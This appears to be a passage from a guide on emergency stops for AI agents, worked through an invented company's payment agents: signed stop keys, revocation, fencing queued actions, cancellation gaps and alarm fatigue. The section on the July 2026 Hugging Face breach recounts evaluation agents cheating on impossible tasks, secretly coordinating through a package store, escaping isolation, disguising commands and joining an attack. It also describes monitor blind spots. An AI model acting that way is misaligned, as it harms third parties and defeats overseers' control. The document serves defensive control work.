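Each operator therefore needs two keys. One is on the operator's phone and signs only throttles, pauses and stops. Like the gateway's local account, it can't release anything. The other is in a separate hardware token with a PIN and signs resumes and overrides.

An operator who has broken his token needs a replacement, but if a token is stolen, the company has to revoke it by telling every harness to reject its signatures. In Cao and Arango Gutierrez's protocol, an agent's owner replaces its key by sending a request authenticated with the current private key. This is convenient for routine changes but doesn't help an owner who has lost the key, and a thief who has copied the key could replace it with his own. The authority to replace a key must therefore come from something other than that key.

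Howlett requires the revocation to be signed with a higher key. The root key, at the top of his hierarchy, must be kept offline and can be used only with the approval of several people. Those are sensible precautions for a key that can replace all the others, but Howlett also uses it to authorise top-level stops. The broadest stop would therefore be delayed while several people approved it and retrieved the key from offline storage. The company should use its own root key only to issue and revoke other keys.

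A revocation takes effect only once it reaches the harness. Cao and Arango Gutierrez let a proxy keep its own copy of the revocation list for up to 60 seconds, with a live feed that can update it sooner. If the feed fails, a thief might still be able to use a stolen key for up to a minute after it is revoked. If he released all 200 agents, they could make 6,000 writes in that minute at the company's illustrative rate. The harness should therefore check the key registry directly before accepting a resume order, and refuse the order if the registry doesn't respond. An old copy of the list is good enough for checking a stop order.

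Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. If a resume key expired at the end of each shift, a thief could use it for only a few hours. Stop keys should last for months, because if they also expired every shift, a failure of the service that renews them would leave the next shift unable to stop anything.

After a key is stolen, the company also has to deal with the orders the thief has already signed. The harness should again stop any agent released with the stolen key since the theft. It should leave stops signed with that key in place until an operator has reviewed each one, because some may have come from the operator rather than the thief.

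### When two people must approve

Requiring a second person is the strongest protection against a stolen or misused key, but that person has to be reachable. Suppose each of the company's three operators is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others.

| Operators the order needs | Calculation | Share of the time they are available |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 − 0.1³ | 99.9% |
| Any two | 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 | 97.2% |
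| All three | 0.9³ | 72.9% |

One person should be enough to authorize a stop, but a resume of many agents or an override that permits deletion should need two. If a stop needed two people, it would fail 2.8% of the time. With four stops a year and a loss of $500,000 for each failure, that would cost $56,000 a year on average, as much as eleven forged stops. Requiring only one person would reduce this to $2,000. When a resume has to wait for a second operator, the result is usually only some idle time, and with four resumes a year such a wait would happen about once in nine years.

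The gain in security can be large. If each operator's key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, a thief obtains at least one of the three in about 3% of years, but at least two in only about 0.03%. All these figures, like the earlier ones for backup paths, assume that thefts and outages are independent. If the three operators share a mobile network that is down 1% of the time, the chance that nobody can order a stop rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. One break-in to a shared sign-in service could also expose every key that depends on it.

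The company can make a second approver easier to find by letting more people approve. If the head of operations and the owner of the credential service may also approve, and are reachable as often as the operators, at least two of the five will be available more than 99.9% of the time. Aylward suggests requiring approval from three of five people for high-risk changes to an agent's software. On the same assumptions, three of five would be available 99.1% of the time, more often than two of three.

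None of this helps if the second person approves whatever the first one sends. He should see the evidence for himself, such as the restored supplier list, and sign from his own device. If he doesn't answer, the order should fail. Cao and Arango Gutierrez make this the default for tool calls awaiting a person's approval, with a 300-second limit. They advise against letting unanswered calls proceed, except for low-impact tools.

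Aylward also requires signatures from several regions before an authority can shut down a whole fleet. The harm from one false order may justify this when the authority could halt thousands of other firms' agents. The company owns all 200 of its agents and can release them within minutes, so one operator's signature should still be enough to stop them all.

### Three drafts on emergency stops

The proposals of Howlett, Aylward and Saha differ most in what happens after someone has given a valid order.

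| | Howlett | Aylward | Saha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a stop | Any authority, for the agents below it | The authority, the agent's operator, or a protected kernel that the agent can't modify | Anyone with the administrator role |
| Protection against replay | A time and an optional expiry in the examples | A new key for each message in a session | A secure connection, and permits that work once |
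| What can overrule a valid stop | No one outside the chain of authority | A vote of the agents, in the two highest tiers | No policy entry |
| What the agent needs to restart | An order from the same or a higher authority, except after "Terminate" | A restart token | Release of the kill switch, then a new decision on each action |
| Stated expiry of the draft | 10 December 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 21 February 2027 |

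All three are individual drafts, as is the one by Cao and Arango Gutierrez, which listed an expiry date of 17 September 2026. No IETF working group has adopted any of them, and a company that built its harness around one might find that nobody else ever uses the format.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has more standing because the IETF's WIMSE working group has adopted it and continued it under a new name. The group works on identity for software that runs across several systems. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that the IETF has approved it. Kasselman and colleagues combine existing standards for identity, signed messages and permissions, and define no new protocol.

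The company should do the same, using an established signature format and its own short list of fields. It can adopt Saha's rule that a stop comes before every policy, and Aylward's separate restart token. However, a signature proves nothing about what happens next. Abak (2026) points out in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* that a record that someone sent a stop does not show that anything received or applied it.

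## Making a stop reach every task, helper and credential

Suppose the signature is valid and the harness accepts the stop for agent 41. The order left the operator's console at 14:02:00 and arrived a second later. At that moment, in this invented case, the agent has seven things open:

- a request that the model is still answering
- a script, running as a separate process, that is paying a batch of invoices
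- an approval request on an operator's screen for a merger of two customer records
- a helper that checks suppliers' bank details
- a credential for the payment service, and a narrower one derived from it that the helper holds
- three payment instructions in the broker's queue
- one payment that the payment service has accepted and the bank has not yet settled

Ending the agent's loop closes only the first of these.

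### New calls, running processes and open approvals

The harness first blocks any new work from starting. It needs to check for a stop before each model request as well as before each tool call. For 8 seconds it still allows the tools that complete or roll back the current invoice. It discards anything else the model returns.

If the script has not reached a safe point when the 8 seconds are over, the harness has to end the script and any programs it started. Harnesses often fail at this. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks (libraries that companies use to build harnesses), including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The tests used small fixed programs instead of a model and logged when each action took effect. None of the six reliably prevented further effects after a stop. In every framework where Khan could build the test, a tool running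 on its own thread kept running after the run was cancelled, and its action took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation.

Pausing for approval had a similar gap. In all five frameworks that can ask a person to approve an action, a second action in the same step ran during the pause, so a rejection came too late to prevent it.

These small programs show that the failures can happen, but not how common they are. When live models drove unmodified frameworks, the second action escaped in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural retail tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the gap did not appear. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework. Every action with an outside effect must pass through it, and it refuses everything from a cancelled run. The gate blocked every failure Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each write, provided no action could bypass it.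 The company's gateway can do the same job under the same condition.

The harness also has to withdraw the approval request. Otherwise an operator who finds it at 14:20 and taps "allow" could merge two customer records on behalf of a stopped agent. The harness should record that nobody refused the merger, because the model may drop legitimate work if it later reads "denied".

### Card S2 and the harness that failed it

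*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes 30 decisions that a harness builder has to make, each on a "card" with a rule to test. The cards come mainly from building Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop harness. Card S2 covers stops, and its rule has five clauses. "Tested" means a check of the clause had passed in Crewroom when Joshi recorded the evidence. "Open" means the matter is unresolved or the clause proved false in Crewroom.

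| Clause | What must hold after the harness accepts a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| a | No tool starts, and the harness creates no model request | Tested |
| b | The harness withdraws every open approval request of that turn | Tested |
| c | The helpers stop and say who stopped them | Tested |
| d | The model later hears only what is true | Open |
| e | The process runs its closing routines and exits with its stated code | Open |

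Clauses d and e proved false when Joshi ran Crewroom in one-shot mode, in which it does a single task and exits. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately listed the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running until its work was done. Crewroom waited for it and then exited with code 0, which by convention means success. This happened in all three runs, and no new model request followed. Under Joshi's scoring rule, one false clause fails the whole item, so S2 is among the 14 of 30 checklist items that Crewroom failed. Crewroom passed 11, and Joshi did not test the other 5.

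For a company that pays invoices, the false report may do more damage than the slow stop, because an operator who reads that a payment was aborted may pay the supplier a second time by hand. None of the five clauses expressly requires a running command to end. Joshi's test for the card checks that no process is left alive, and the company should put that requirement in the rule itself.

Joshi was the only assessor of a private program, so we can infer little about other harnesses from the count of 14. The failed stop is more credible than a pass would have been, because builders have little reason to invent faults in their own products. The failure also agrees with what Khan found in the frameworks.

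Most of the card's corner cases are races between the stop and another event. If an operator's "allow" arrives late, a step can run after the stop. If a stop arrives while the harness is waiting to retry a failed request, the harness may handle it as another failure. The harness can also crash on exit and skip its closing routines. Killing a one-shot run before it is ready to receive signals can leave its command running. To catch such races, Joshi recommends stopping the harness thirty times with an approval open and thirty times during a slow closing routine. The test counts requests by sequence number because two events can occur in the same millisecond. One of Crewroom's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause.

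### Helpers and the credentials they hold

Clause c is harder to satisfy when helpers run on other machines. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises a risk-management standard from UC Berkeley for treating shutdown as the end of a single entity. An agent that has delegated tasks, distributed keys and started parallel threads is no longer a single entity, and killing it does not stop its helpers.

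A list of helpers can be out of date within a second if one of them starts another, so the company should mark the whole task as stopped before it looks for helpers. Every harness should refuse to start a helper for a marked task. The credential service also needs to record which credentials derive from others, so that it can revoke both agent 41's credential and the helper's. Revoking only the parent credential may leave the derived one working.

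Stopping one agent is harder when it shares a helper with another. Suppose a helper checks bank details for agents 41 and 57. If the stop for agent 41 also kills the helper, agent 57 loses a helper it was entitled to use. *VERA* (2026) requires that such a helper stay active after one delegation is revoked, as long as another valid authority supports it. Once none does, the helper must lose its authority, even if the delegation chain crosses company boundaries.

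When the operator stops two agents at once, the software has to work out the two stops jointly. If it works out the stops for agents 41 and 57 separately, it finds each time that the other agent still supports the helper they share, and leaves that helper running.

The company can avoid this problem by giving each agent its own helpers, though this means running more processes. If agents share a helper and the operator can't tell whose work is causing the harm, the operator should stop the helper as well, because a mistaken stop does little damage.

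### Queued messages and retired task numbers

Agent 41 has two kinds of queued messages, invoices and payment instructions. The broker can hold the invoices, which the agent has not started processing, or pass them to another agent. But the agent has already sent the three payment instructions, and the payment service will carry them out even if all of the agent's processes are dead.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe this case and propose a two-part remedy. A central ledger gives each grant of authority a version number. A stop retires the number, so nobody can issue a new credential or start a new helper under it. Each service that can carry out an action then installs a fence, a local rule that blocks anything depending on the retired number.

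The fence is essential. In their tests, two runs with only a cancellation and one with only the retired number let an already scheduled action go through. Two runs with both measures refused it, as did a run after a restart and a run with a leftover process. These few small runs used no real outside service, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't establish how reliable it would be in a bank.

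In the company's version, all of agent 41's current work might carry the number 41-7. At 14:02:10, when the time allowed for closing the current invoice runs out, the payment service starts refusing everything marked 41-7, including the three instructions in the queue. Refusing this work any earlier could block the step that completes or rolls back the invoice. If an operator later resumes the agent, it works under 41-8, and the payment service still refuses anything marked 41-7. This lets the company enforce its condition that actions queued before a stop do not run by themselves.

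Checking queues is less reliable than using a fence, because an operator may find the broker's outgoing queue empty just before a message enters it, and the payment service's inbox empty just before the message arrives. Zhu and Wang therefore require an exact account of every message handed from one system to another. Their procedure gives one of three answers: the stopped task can cause no further protected action, it still can, or the evidence is inconclusive. A timeout never counts as success. If an outside service offers no way to query it, fence it or obtain a final receipt, and its permissions do not expire, it can never support the first answer.

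A fence cannot recall the payment that the payment service had already accepted. The harness should list that payment with its invoice number so a person can try to recall it before the bank settles it.

### Six places to halt a system

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agentic system, and something survives a halt at each.

| Place | What a halt there achieves | What survives or goes wrong | Who usually controls it |
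|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no further output | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
| The interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses access to a tool | The harness, which may retry, use another tool or find another route | Deployer |
| The server that runs the harness | The harness stops | The model, and someone can start the harness again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
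| The servers that run the model | The model answers no requests | The harness, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The processors beneath the model | The model loses its computing hardware | Processors already in use, since export controls govern their purchase and not their operation | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment goes dark | Effects elsewhere, and the cut may corrupt the logs | Utility or data centre |

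The rows are not listed in shutdown order. Perez also notes a place that is not on his list, the channel agents use to communicate with each other. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents used a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. If the company's agents can leave files for one another, a stop has to close that route too.

Even a halt at all six places does not undo the payments the agent has made, the messages it has sent or the records it has changed. The company controls the second and third places, and the power to its own machines. It therefore needs to stop the harness and cut the agent's access to tools, then deal separately with what the agent has already done. Cutting the power could destroy the records the company needs to do this.

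The law does little to coordinate a stop across these places. Perez found no legal instrument that provides for stopping a system at several of them at once. The EU AI Act specifies who must notify whom when a high-risk system presents a risk, but these notification rules do not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

### Cancelling work at another firm

Agent 41 may also have started work on another firm's server, where the company can only ask for that work to stop. The Model Context Protocol (2025), or MCP, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. In its November 2025 version, a sender cancels a request by sending a notice with the request's identifier. The receiver "should" stop processing, free its resources and send no response. In a technical standard, "should" allows exceptions for good reason, and MCP expressly allows the receiver to ignore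 the notice in some cases, such as when it doesn't recognise the request. A later MCP draft describes cancellation as optional.

A receiver that obeys the cancellation notice sends no response, so the sender can't tell whether the notice worked or was lost. The MCP version of 28 July 2026 doesn't solve this problem. To cancel a request over HTTP, the sender closes the stream that would have carried the answer, so the server can't use that stream to report what it had already done.

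The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol introduced tasks, an experimental feature for long jobs. Each task keeps a record of its state and has a separate cancel request, which returns the task's final state. This response is better evidence than silence, but it describes only the record. According to Zhu and Wang, the current rules allow the record to lag behind the request, and a cancelled state does not prove that all the underlying work has ended. They say that A2A, a standard for messages between agents, guarantees only an attempt to cancel.

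The Agent Client Protocol's *request cancellation stabilized* (2026) also makes cancellation optional, but it lets the receiver answer with a partial result or an error that marks the request as cancelled. The company's harness can at least log that answer.

None of these protocols lets the company force another firm's server to stop. Before connecting an agent to an outside tool that moves money or changes records, the company should make sure it can later look up what the tool did. If a tool offers no such record, the agent should use it only when the company could accept the work being completed after a stop.

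### Six facts about one stop

The word "stopped" on a console can refer to very different things. Abak separates six facts, which for agent 41 would be these:

1. The operator decided to stop the agent.
2. The console created the order and emitted it.
3. The order crossed the last boundary that the sender controls, in this case from the console to the broker.
4. The harness received the order and matched its identifier and content.
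5. The harness applied the order, or refused it.
6. Someone observed the intended effect, for example that the payment service had accepted nothing from agent 41 since 14:02:10.

Evidence for one fact does not establish the next. The broker's "accepted" reply confirms the third fact but not the fourth. Crewroom's stop went wrong between the last two, because the harness reported that it had aborted a command that was still running. A missing receipt does not prove that the order failed to arrive, since the receipt itself may have been lost.

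Abak requires a harness that reports an outcome to label it "applied", "refused", "no effect" or "unknown", which keeps the fifth fact separate from the fourth. A missing report never counts as "applied". The company also has to define when its harness sends a receipt. A receipt sent after the harness has read the order proves less than one sent after it has stored the order on disk, and neither proves that the agent has stopped.

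For the sixth fact, independent confirmation has to come from an observer that neither the console nor the harness controls. The payment service's own log qualifies if nobody can alter it through either one. A second program running under the harness's account does not qualify, even if it has a different name and signs its reports with its own key.

### A report on 200 stops

Suppose the operator stops all 200 agents and a program compares the orders sent with the receipts that have come back by 14:02:10. The counts are illustrative, and the categories are Abak's.

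| Result | Stops | What the evidence shows | What the operator does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 188 | The harness received exactly the order that the console sent | Check the payment service's log for writes after the deadline |
| Explicit failure | 2 | A component reported a failure, such as the broker rejecting the order | Block both agents at the gateway, then repair the fault |
| Unconfirmed | 7 | No matching receipt had arrived | Block all seven, then resend the order |
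| Substituted | 1 | The harness received the right identifier with different content | Block the agent, keep both versions and suspect tampering |
| Invalid | 1 | The order or a required record is malformed or fails verification | Block the agent and issue a valid order |
| Indeterminate | 1 | The evidence supports no firmer result | Block the agent and find out what is missing |

Abak's seventh category, for records that contradict each other, is empty here. The counts must add up to the number of stops issued, and they do (188 + 2 + 7 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 200). A total of 199 would mean the report had omitted a stop, possibly the most important one.

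The operator may claim that 188 harnesses received the order, but not yet that 188 agents have stopped or that the other 12 are still running. The overall result can't be a pass, and he may call it a failure because two components explicitly reported failures. If the seven missing receipts had been the only problem, the result would have been inconclusive.

He should block the 12 doubtful agents before anyone investigates. If all of them are still working, they make 6 writes a second, or 360 a minute, and blocking an agent that has already stopped does no harm. An attacker who can suppress receipts could use this rule to get healthy agents blocked. Abak warns of such attacks, but at this company they would only leave some agents idle for a while.

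The 188 harnesses need a second check. Suppose the payment service's log shows that three of them have made payments since the deadline. Those three received the order but did not carry it out, so the operator blocks them too. The log also shows that the payment service has accepted nothing from the other 185 since the deadline. The operator has to check the customer database's log separately.

At 14:07, five of the seven missing receipts arrive, and a second report shows 193 confirmed stops and 2 unconfirmed. The company should also keep the first report, because it records what the operator knew when he blocked the agents. A resent order should keep its original identifier, or at least refer to the first attempt. Otherwise, one stop that failed three times would look like three unrelated failures. The program should also list any receipt for a stop that the console never sent, which could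 indicate a forged order.

Abak's scheme is a way of keeping accounts that has had little practical use so far. By 30 August 2026, Abak's own experimental software had given the expected results on 12 prepared sets of records, but this does not show that the scheme works in a live system. The company can still adopt the categories with little effort, since it needs only the order log and the harnesses' receipts to fill in the table.

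### When 99% is not enough

A more reliable stop would still often leave an agent for the operator to chase. If each agent stops with probability 99%, independently of the others, the probability that all 200 stop is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134,

or about 13%. On average two agents carry on, and between them they make a write every second, or 3,600 an hour. If each agent also has three helpers that stop with the same probability, there are 800 processes to halt, and the chance that all of them stop falls to about 0.03%.

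To have a 99% chance of stopping all 200 agents, the company would need each stop to fail at most about once in 20,000 attempts. Adding a second path is an easier way to get close to 99%. If the gateway catches 99% of the agents that the harness misses, each agent has a 0.01% chance of escaping both, and all 200 stop about 98% of the time.

But failures are rarely independent. At the other extreme, a single bug could make every harness fail together in 1% of emergencies, leaving all 200 agents running. They would all stop in the other 99%. The gateway helps here too, as long as it doesn't run the same faulty code.

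### What to know before work restarts

The instruments Perez surveyed contain little about restarts, but he points to one restart that followed a sequence. After the US government's order of June 2026, Anthropic's two models returned in stages, and Claude Fable 5 came back worldwide only after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

Before resuming agent 41, the company's operator has to know that the stop is complete. If one of the agent's old processes is still running, a resume puts two copies to work on the same invoices. He also has to know the cause and have evidence that it is gone, such as a restored supplier list that someone has checked. A machine restart must not count as a resume. Joshi lists a case in which a marker left by an earlier crash survives a deliberate stop, so the next restart continues the work a person had stopped.

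The next step is to determine the outcome of every call that the stop interrupted. After a crash, Crewroom gives such a call the result "outcome unknown, check before repeating", which is the right instruction for a payment. It gives the same warning for calls that never started, which leads to unnecessary checks. The opposite error, marking a completed payment as "not run", could lead the company to pay the supplier twice. If each of the 200 agents had one call in progress and a person needed a minute to check each call, the checks would take more than three hours. A program could settle most of them by matching invoice numbers in the ledger and the payment service.

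The framework itself may repeat work when a paused run resumes. Khan found that the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph both restart the paused step from its beginning, so an action taken in that step before the pause happened twice. Three other frameworks kept the completed work. The company should give every payment a permanent number and have the payment service refuse a second payment with the same number. The number has to be tied to the invoice, because agent 41's task number changes when the agent resumes.

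Things may also have changed while the agent was idle. For example, a clerk may have paid an urgent invoice by hand that the model's conversation still lists as due. Before the first new request, the harness should add a short record of what finished, what did not run, what remains unknown and what people have changed since. The harness should not revive the approval request for merging customer records. If the agent still needs the merger, it has to ask again, because the records may have changed since the operator saw them.

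The operator can then issue new credentials and sign a resume command for one agent, at a reduced rate, before releasing the rest. If the supplier list is still wrong and the monitor again takes 60 seconds to detect the errors, one agent at a tenth of its normal rate would make 3 wrong writes, compared with 30 at its normal rate and 6,000 if all 200 agents ran at full speed.

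## Handling alarms from agents to people

Operators order a stop only once they know something is wrong, and at a company with 200 agents they usually find out from an alarm. The alarm may come from the agent, its harness, or a monitor that watches both. Even an alarm that reaches people may not stop the agents. Before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, the people on call received an alarm two weeks before the damage, but the agents kept going.

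### The alarms before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many agents mistakenly given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They began exchanging messages through Artifactory, the store that supplied their software packages, and used flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

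According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June about a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections, inside the research network. Responders traced the sweep to the evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

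On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out Artifactory, another alarm led responders to find that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or its significance, although responders had found it eight days before the second alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company conceding that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

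The June alarm was genuine, and the people who received it found its source, but they had no rule for a genuine alarm whose consequences nobody could yet see. The July alarm exposed a different gap, because what one group of responders knew did not reach the people who later needed it. The invented company can close that gap with little effort by having its alarm system attach to each new alarm every earlier one about the same agent, task or component.

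### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI's monitors examine the agents' tool calls and their chain of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a task. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

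In June the evaluation continued unless someone decided to stop it, whereas under the new rule it stops unless someone can show that the alarm is false. The June responders had confirmed that the port sweep was real, so the rule would probably have led to a pause two weeks before the breach. (OpenAI describes the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, and the June alarm came from a network security tool, so this follows the rule's purpose more than its wording.)

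The company should state in writing that an alarm is false only if the reported event did not happen or someone with the authority to do so had approved that particular action beforehand. An alarm is not false just because the agent was doing its task. A responder in June could have called the alarm false because the traffic came from a test and not from an intruder.

The two periods together allow an hour, which the company's time budget shows is far too long for agents that make payments. The company needs a shorter deadline for these agents or a restriction that applies while the operator decides.

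OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its contents was outside the scope of the investigation. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. It also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that pages staff a hundred times a day would have paged them before the breach too.

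A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can also miss the model's motives, because the chain of thought does not always reflect them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing this, including work by scientists at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their chain of thought.

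The record of an agent's actions can also mislead. METR found that agents successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The company should still base its alarms on records agents can't write to, such as the payment service's log.

### What counts as an alarm and what it should contain

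A message should count as an alarm only if a person must act on it soon and is able to. A change to a supplier's bank details that nobody requested meets this test, but a missing order number does not, because the invoice can wait until morning.

The company can let its agents raise alarms, since an agent may notice something no monitor checks for, such as an invoice containing a request for customer records. But it can't rely on agents to do so. In Munirathinam's tests, no agent passed on a server's warning to its operator, and METR describes agents that recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their tasks and joined in anyway. So the monitor has to work whether or not the agent reports anything.

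An operator woken by an alarm at 02:00 needs enough information to choose an action without searching through logs first. An alarm about agent 41 might look like this invented example.

| Field | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code and severity | Bank details changed without a request, high | Monitor |
| Observation | 12 suppliers changed in 24 seconds | Payment service's log |
| Task | Pay this week's invoices | Harness |
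| Agent's explanation | "The suppliers sent new details" | Agent, labelled as unverified |
| Current state | No new payments to these 12 suppliers since 02:03 | Gateway |
| Related alarms | One about the same supplier list, three days ago | Alarm system |
| Choices | Stop, release or redirect, and whether anyone can undo the result | Harness |
| Next recipient | Operator 2, at 02:05 | Alarm system |

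The agent's explanation needs its own label because it is the field an attacker can influence most easily. Text planted in an invoice could lead the agent to describe the changes as a routine test.

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a more formal version of such a message. Like the drafts on stops, it is one person's Internet-Draft. In this design, the enforcement point builds and signs the request instead of the agent. The request contains the reason for the escalation, the agent's goal and stated confidence, the action the agent asked for, the current state of the record, and an ordered list of people to contact. Services that deliver the request may not shorten or summarise it.

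Sato also regulates the wording and order of the choices. A description may state that an action will delete a booking, but not that it will "unfortunately" do so. By default, the options appear in random or alphabetical order, so that the system can't use the order to steer the operator. This rule is questionable in an emergency, because alphabetical order always puts "approve" above "terminate", and random order makes a tired operator search for the stop button. The company should keep the stop button in the same place on every alarm.

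### Who answers, and what the agent does meanwhile

Sato's mechanism contacts people one at a time, in an order fixed in advance. Each person has a time limit of at least 60 seconds to decide. If the time runs out, the system notifies the next person within 30 seconds. If a message can't be delivered, the system moves on without waiting for the limit. Each person can ask for more time once, up to the length of the original limit.

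If the company gives each of its three operators two minutes, and none of them answers or asks for more time, the last operator's time runs out after about six minutes. Notifying all three at once would be faster, but each might assume that another was handling the alarm, as the riders may have done at the escalator in Somerville. One compromise is to page the next operator if the first has not accepted the alarm within a minute, but to let the first keep the decision once he accepts. Accepting an alarm and deciding what to do need separate time limits, because someone can accept one and fall asleep again.

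While a request is open, the enforcement point blocks the agent from changing the record concerned, whatever the agent's normal permissions, so that the operator doesn't decide about a situation that has already changed. The agent may still read and plan. However, Sato allows no exceptions to this freeze, so an invoice that has a ledger entry but no payment stays in that state until someone answers. The company's harness should let the agent complete or roll back its current invoice before the freeze starts, unless the alarm is about that invoice.

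The operator can approve the action, approve it with constraints, redirect the agent to a different action, terminate the session, defer the decision, or approve extra spending when the agent's budget is short. After an approval, the system checks the action against its rules again, and a refusal at that point overrides the approval.

Termination is harder to order than approval, but in an emergency it should be easier. The system rejects a termination unless the person includes a written explanation with a safety reason, while most approvals need no explanation. By the company's earlier reasoning, an order that removes a power should be easy to give. The system should accept the termination immediately and ask for the explanation afterwards.

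### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Whether any of this works depends on how many alarms the operators receive. Suppose the company's monitor examines only the riskier writes, 100,000 of them a day, and one of those is dangerous. The monitor detects a dangerous action 90% of the time and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. (These figures and those in the calculations below are illustrative.) On average, it raises 100 false alarms and 0.9 real ones a day. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are real, and reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours a day, more than two full shifts.

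In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

*q* = *bd*/(*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

| False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 101 | 0.9% | 17 hours |
| 0.01% | 11 | 8% | 1.8 hours |
| 0.001% | 1.9 | 47% | 19 minutes |

In the first row, a monitor that caught every dangerous action would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.9% to 1%. For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to be about as small as *b*, which is one in 100,000. Checking more actions would also produce more false alarms. If the monitor checked all 100 writes a second that the agents can make, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 8,640 false alarms a day.

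The 30-minute rule becomes disruptive with so many alarms. Suppose one operator is on duty at all times, each review takes ten minutes, and the 101 daily alarms arrive at random. About a fifth of them would wait more than 20 minutes for a review to start, so the operator couldn't finish reviewing them within 30 minutes. Under OpenAI's rule, the company would pause an agent about 21 times a day, nearly always unnecessarily.

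More likely, people would stop reading the alarms carefully. If the operators have four hours a day for alarms, they can review 24 of the 101. If they chose those at random, they would catch the dangerous action about 21% of the time, although the monitor detects it 90% of the time. With a monitor that detected it only 60% of the time but raised 11 alarms a day, they would catch it almost three times as often, because they could review every alarm.

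A second check can reduce the number of alarms while missing fewer real ones. If a program or another model dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, the number of alarms per day falls from 101 to about two, and nearly half of those are real. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. A second copy of the same model, reading the same log, will probably find the same harmless payments suspicious.

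### Alarm overload in control rooms and hospitals

Process plants such as refineries have dealt with excessive alarms for decades. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of British industrial firms, treats an average of one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for an operator in steady conditions. ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm management, gives a similar figure of about 150 a day. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, a rate at which an operator is likely to miss some.

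The company's 101 alarms a day would meet the daily limit but still occupy someone for 17 hours. The limit suits an operator who is already watching the plant and can often respond by adjusting a valve. Someone who has to work out why an agent changed a bank account needs longer, so the company should limit review time as well as the number of alarms. It also has to plan for alarm floods, which a corrupted supplier list would cause. Merging repeated alarms helps, but someone still has to read each distinct one.

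Hospitals show what happens when most alarms are false. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from bedside monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days. Of the 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms that they checked by hand, about 89% were false. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related incidents reported between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. Not all of these deaths can be attributed to alarm fatigue, because the causes also included alarms that staff had switched off or couldn't hear. About 11% of the heart alarms that Drew and colleagues checked were real, twelve times the share in the company's worst case, so it would be unwise to expect the company's operators to stay more attentive than intensive care nurses.

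Sato tries to detect when a person stops reading. In the draft's example, a purchasing agent sends 47 confirmation requests in 90 minutes. By the fortieth approval, the approver takes under 3 seconds, down from 45. The system then blocks further approvals from him and imposes a 30-minute rest.

According to Sato's June version, the rest begins when the person's readiness score falls below 0.40 and at least one other sign is present, such as three consecutive approvals in under 10 seconds each. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted average of five measures: whether his decisions are getting faster (25%), whether they vary (20%), whether he gives explanations where the draft recommends them (20%), how long he has been working (20%) and signs of emotional strain (15%).

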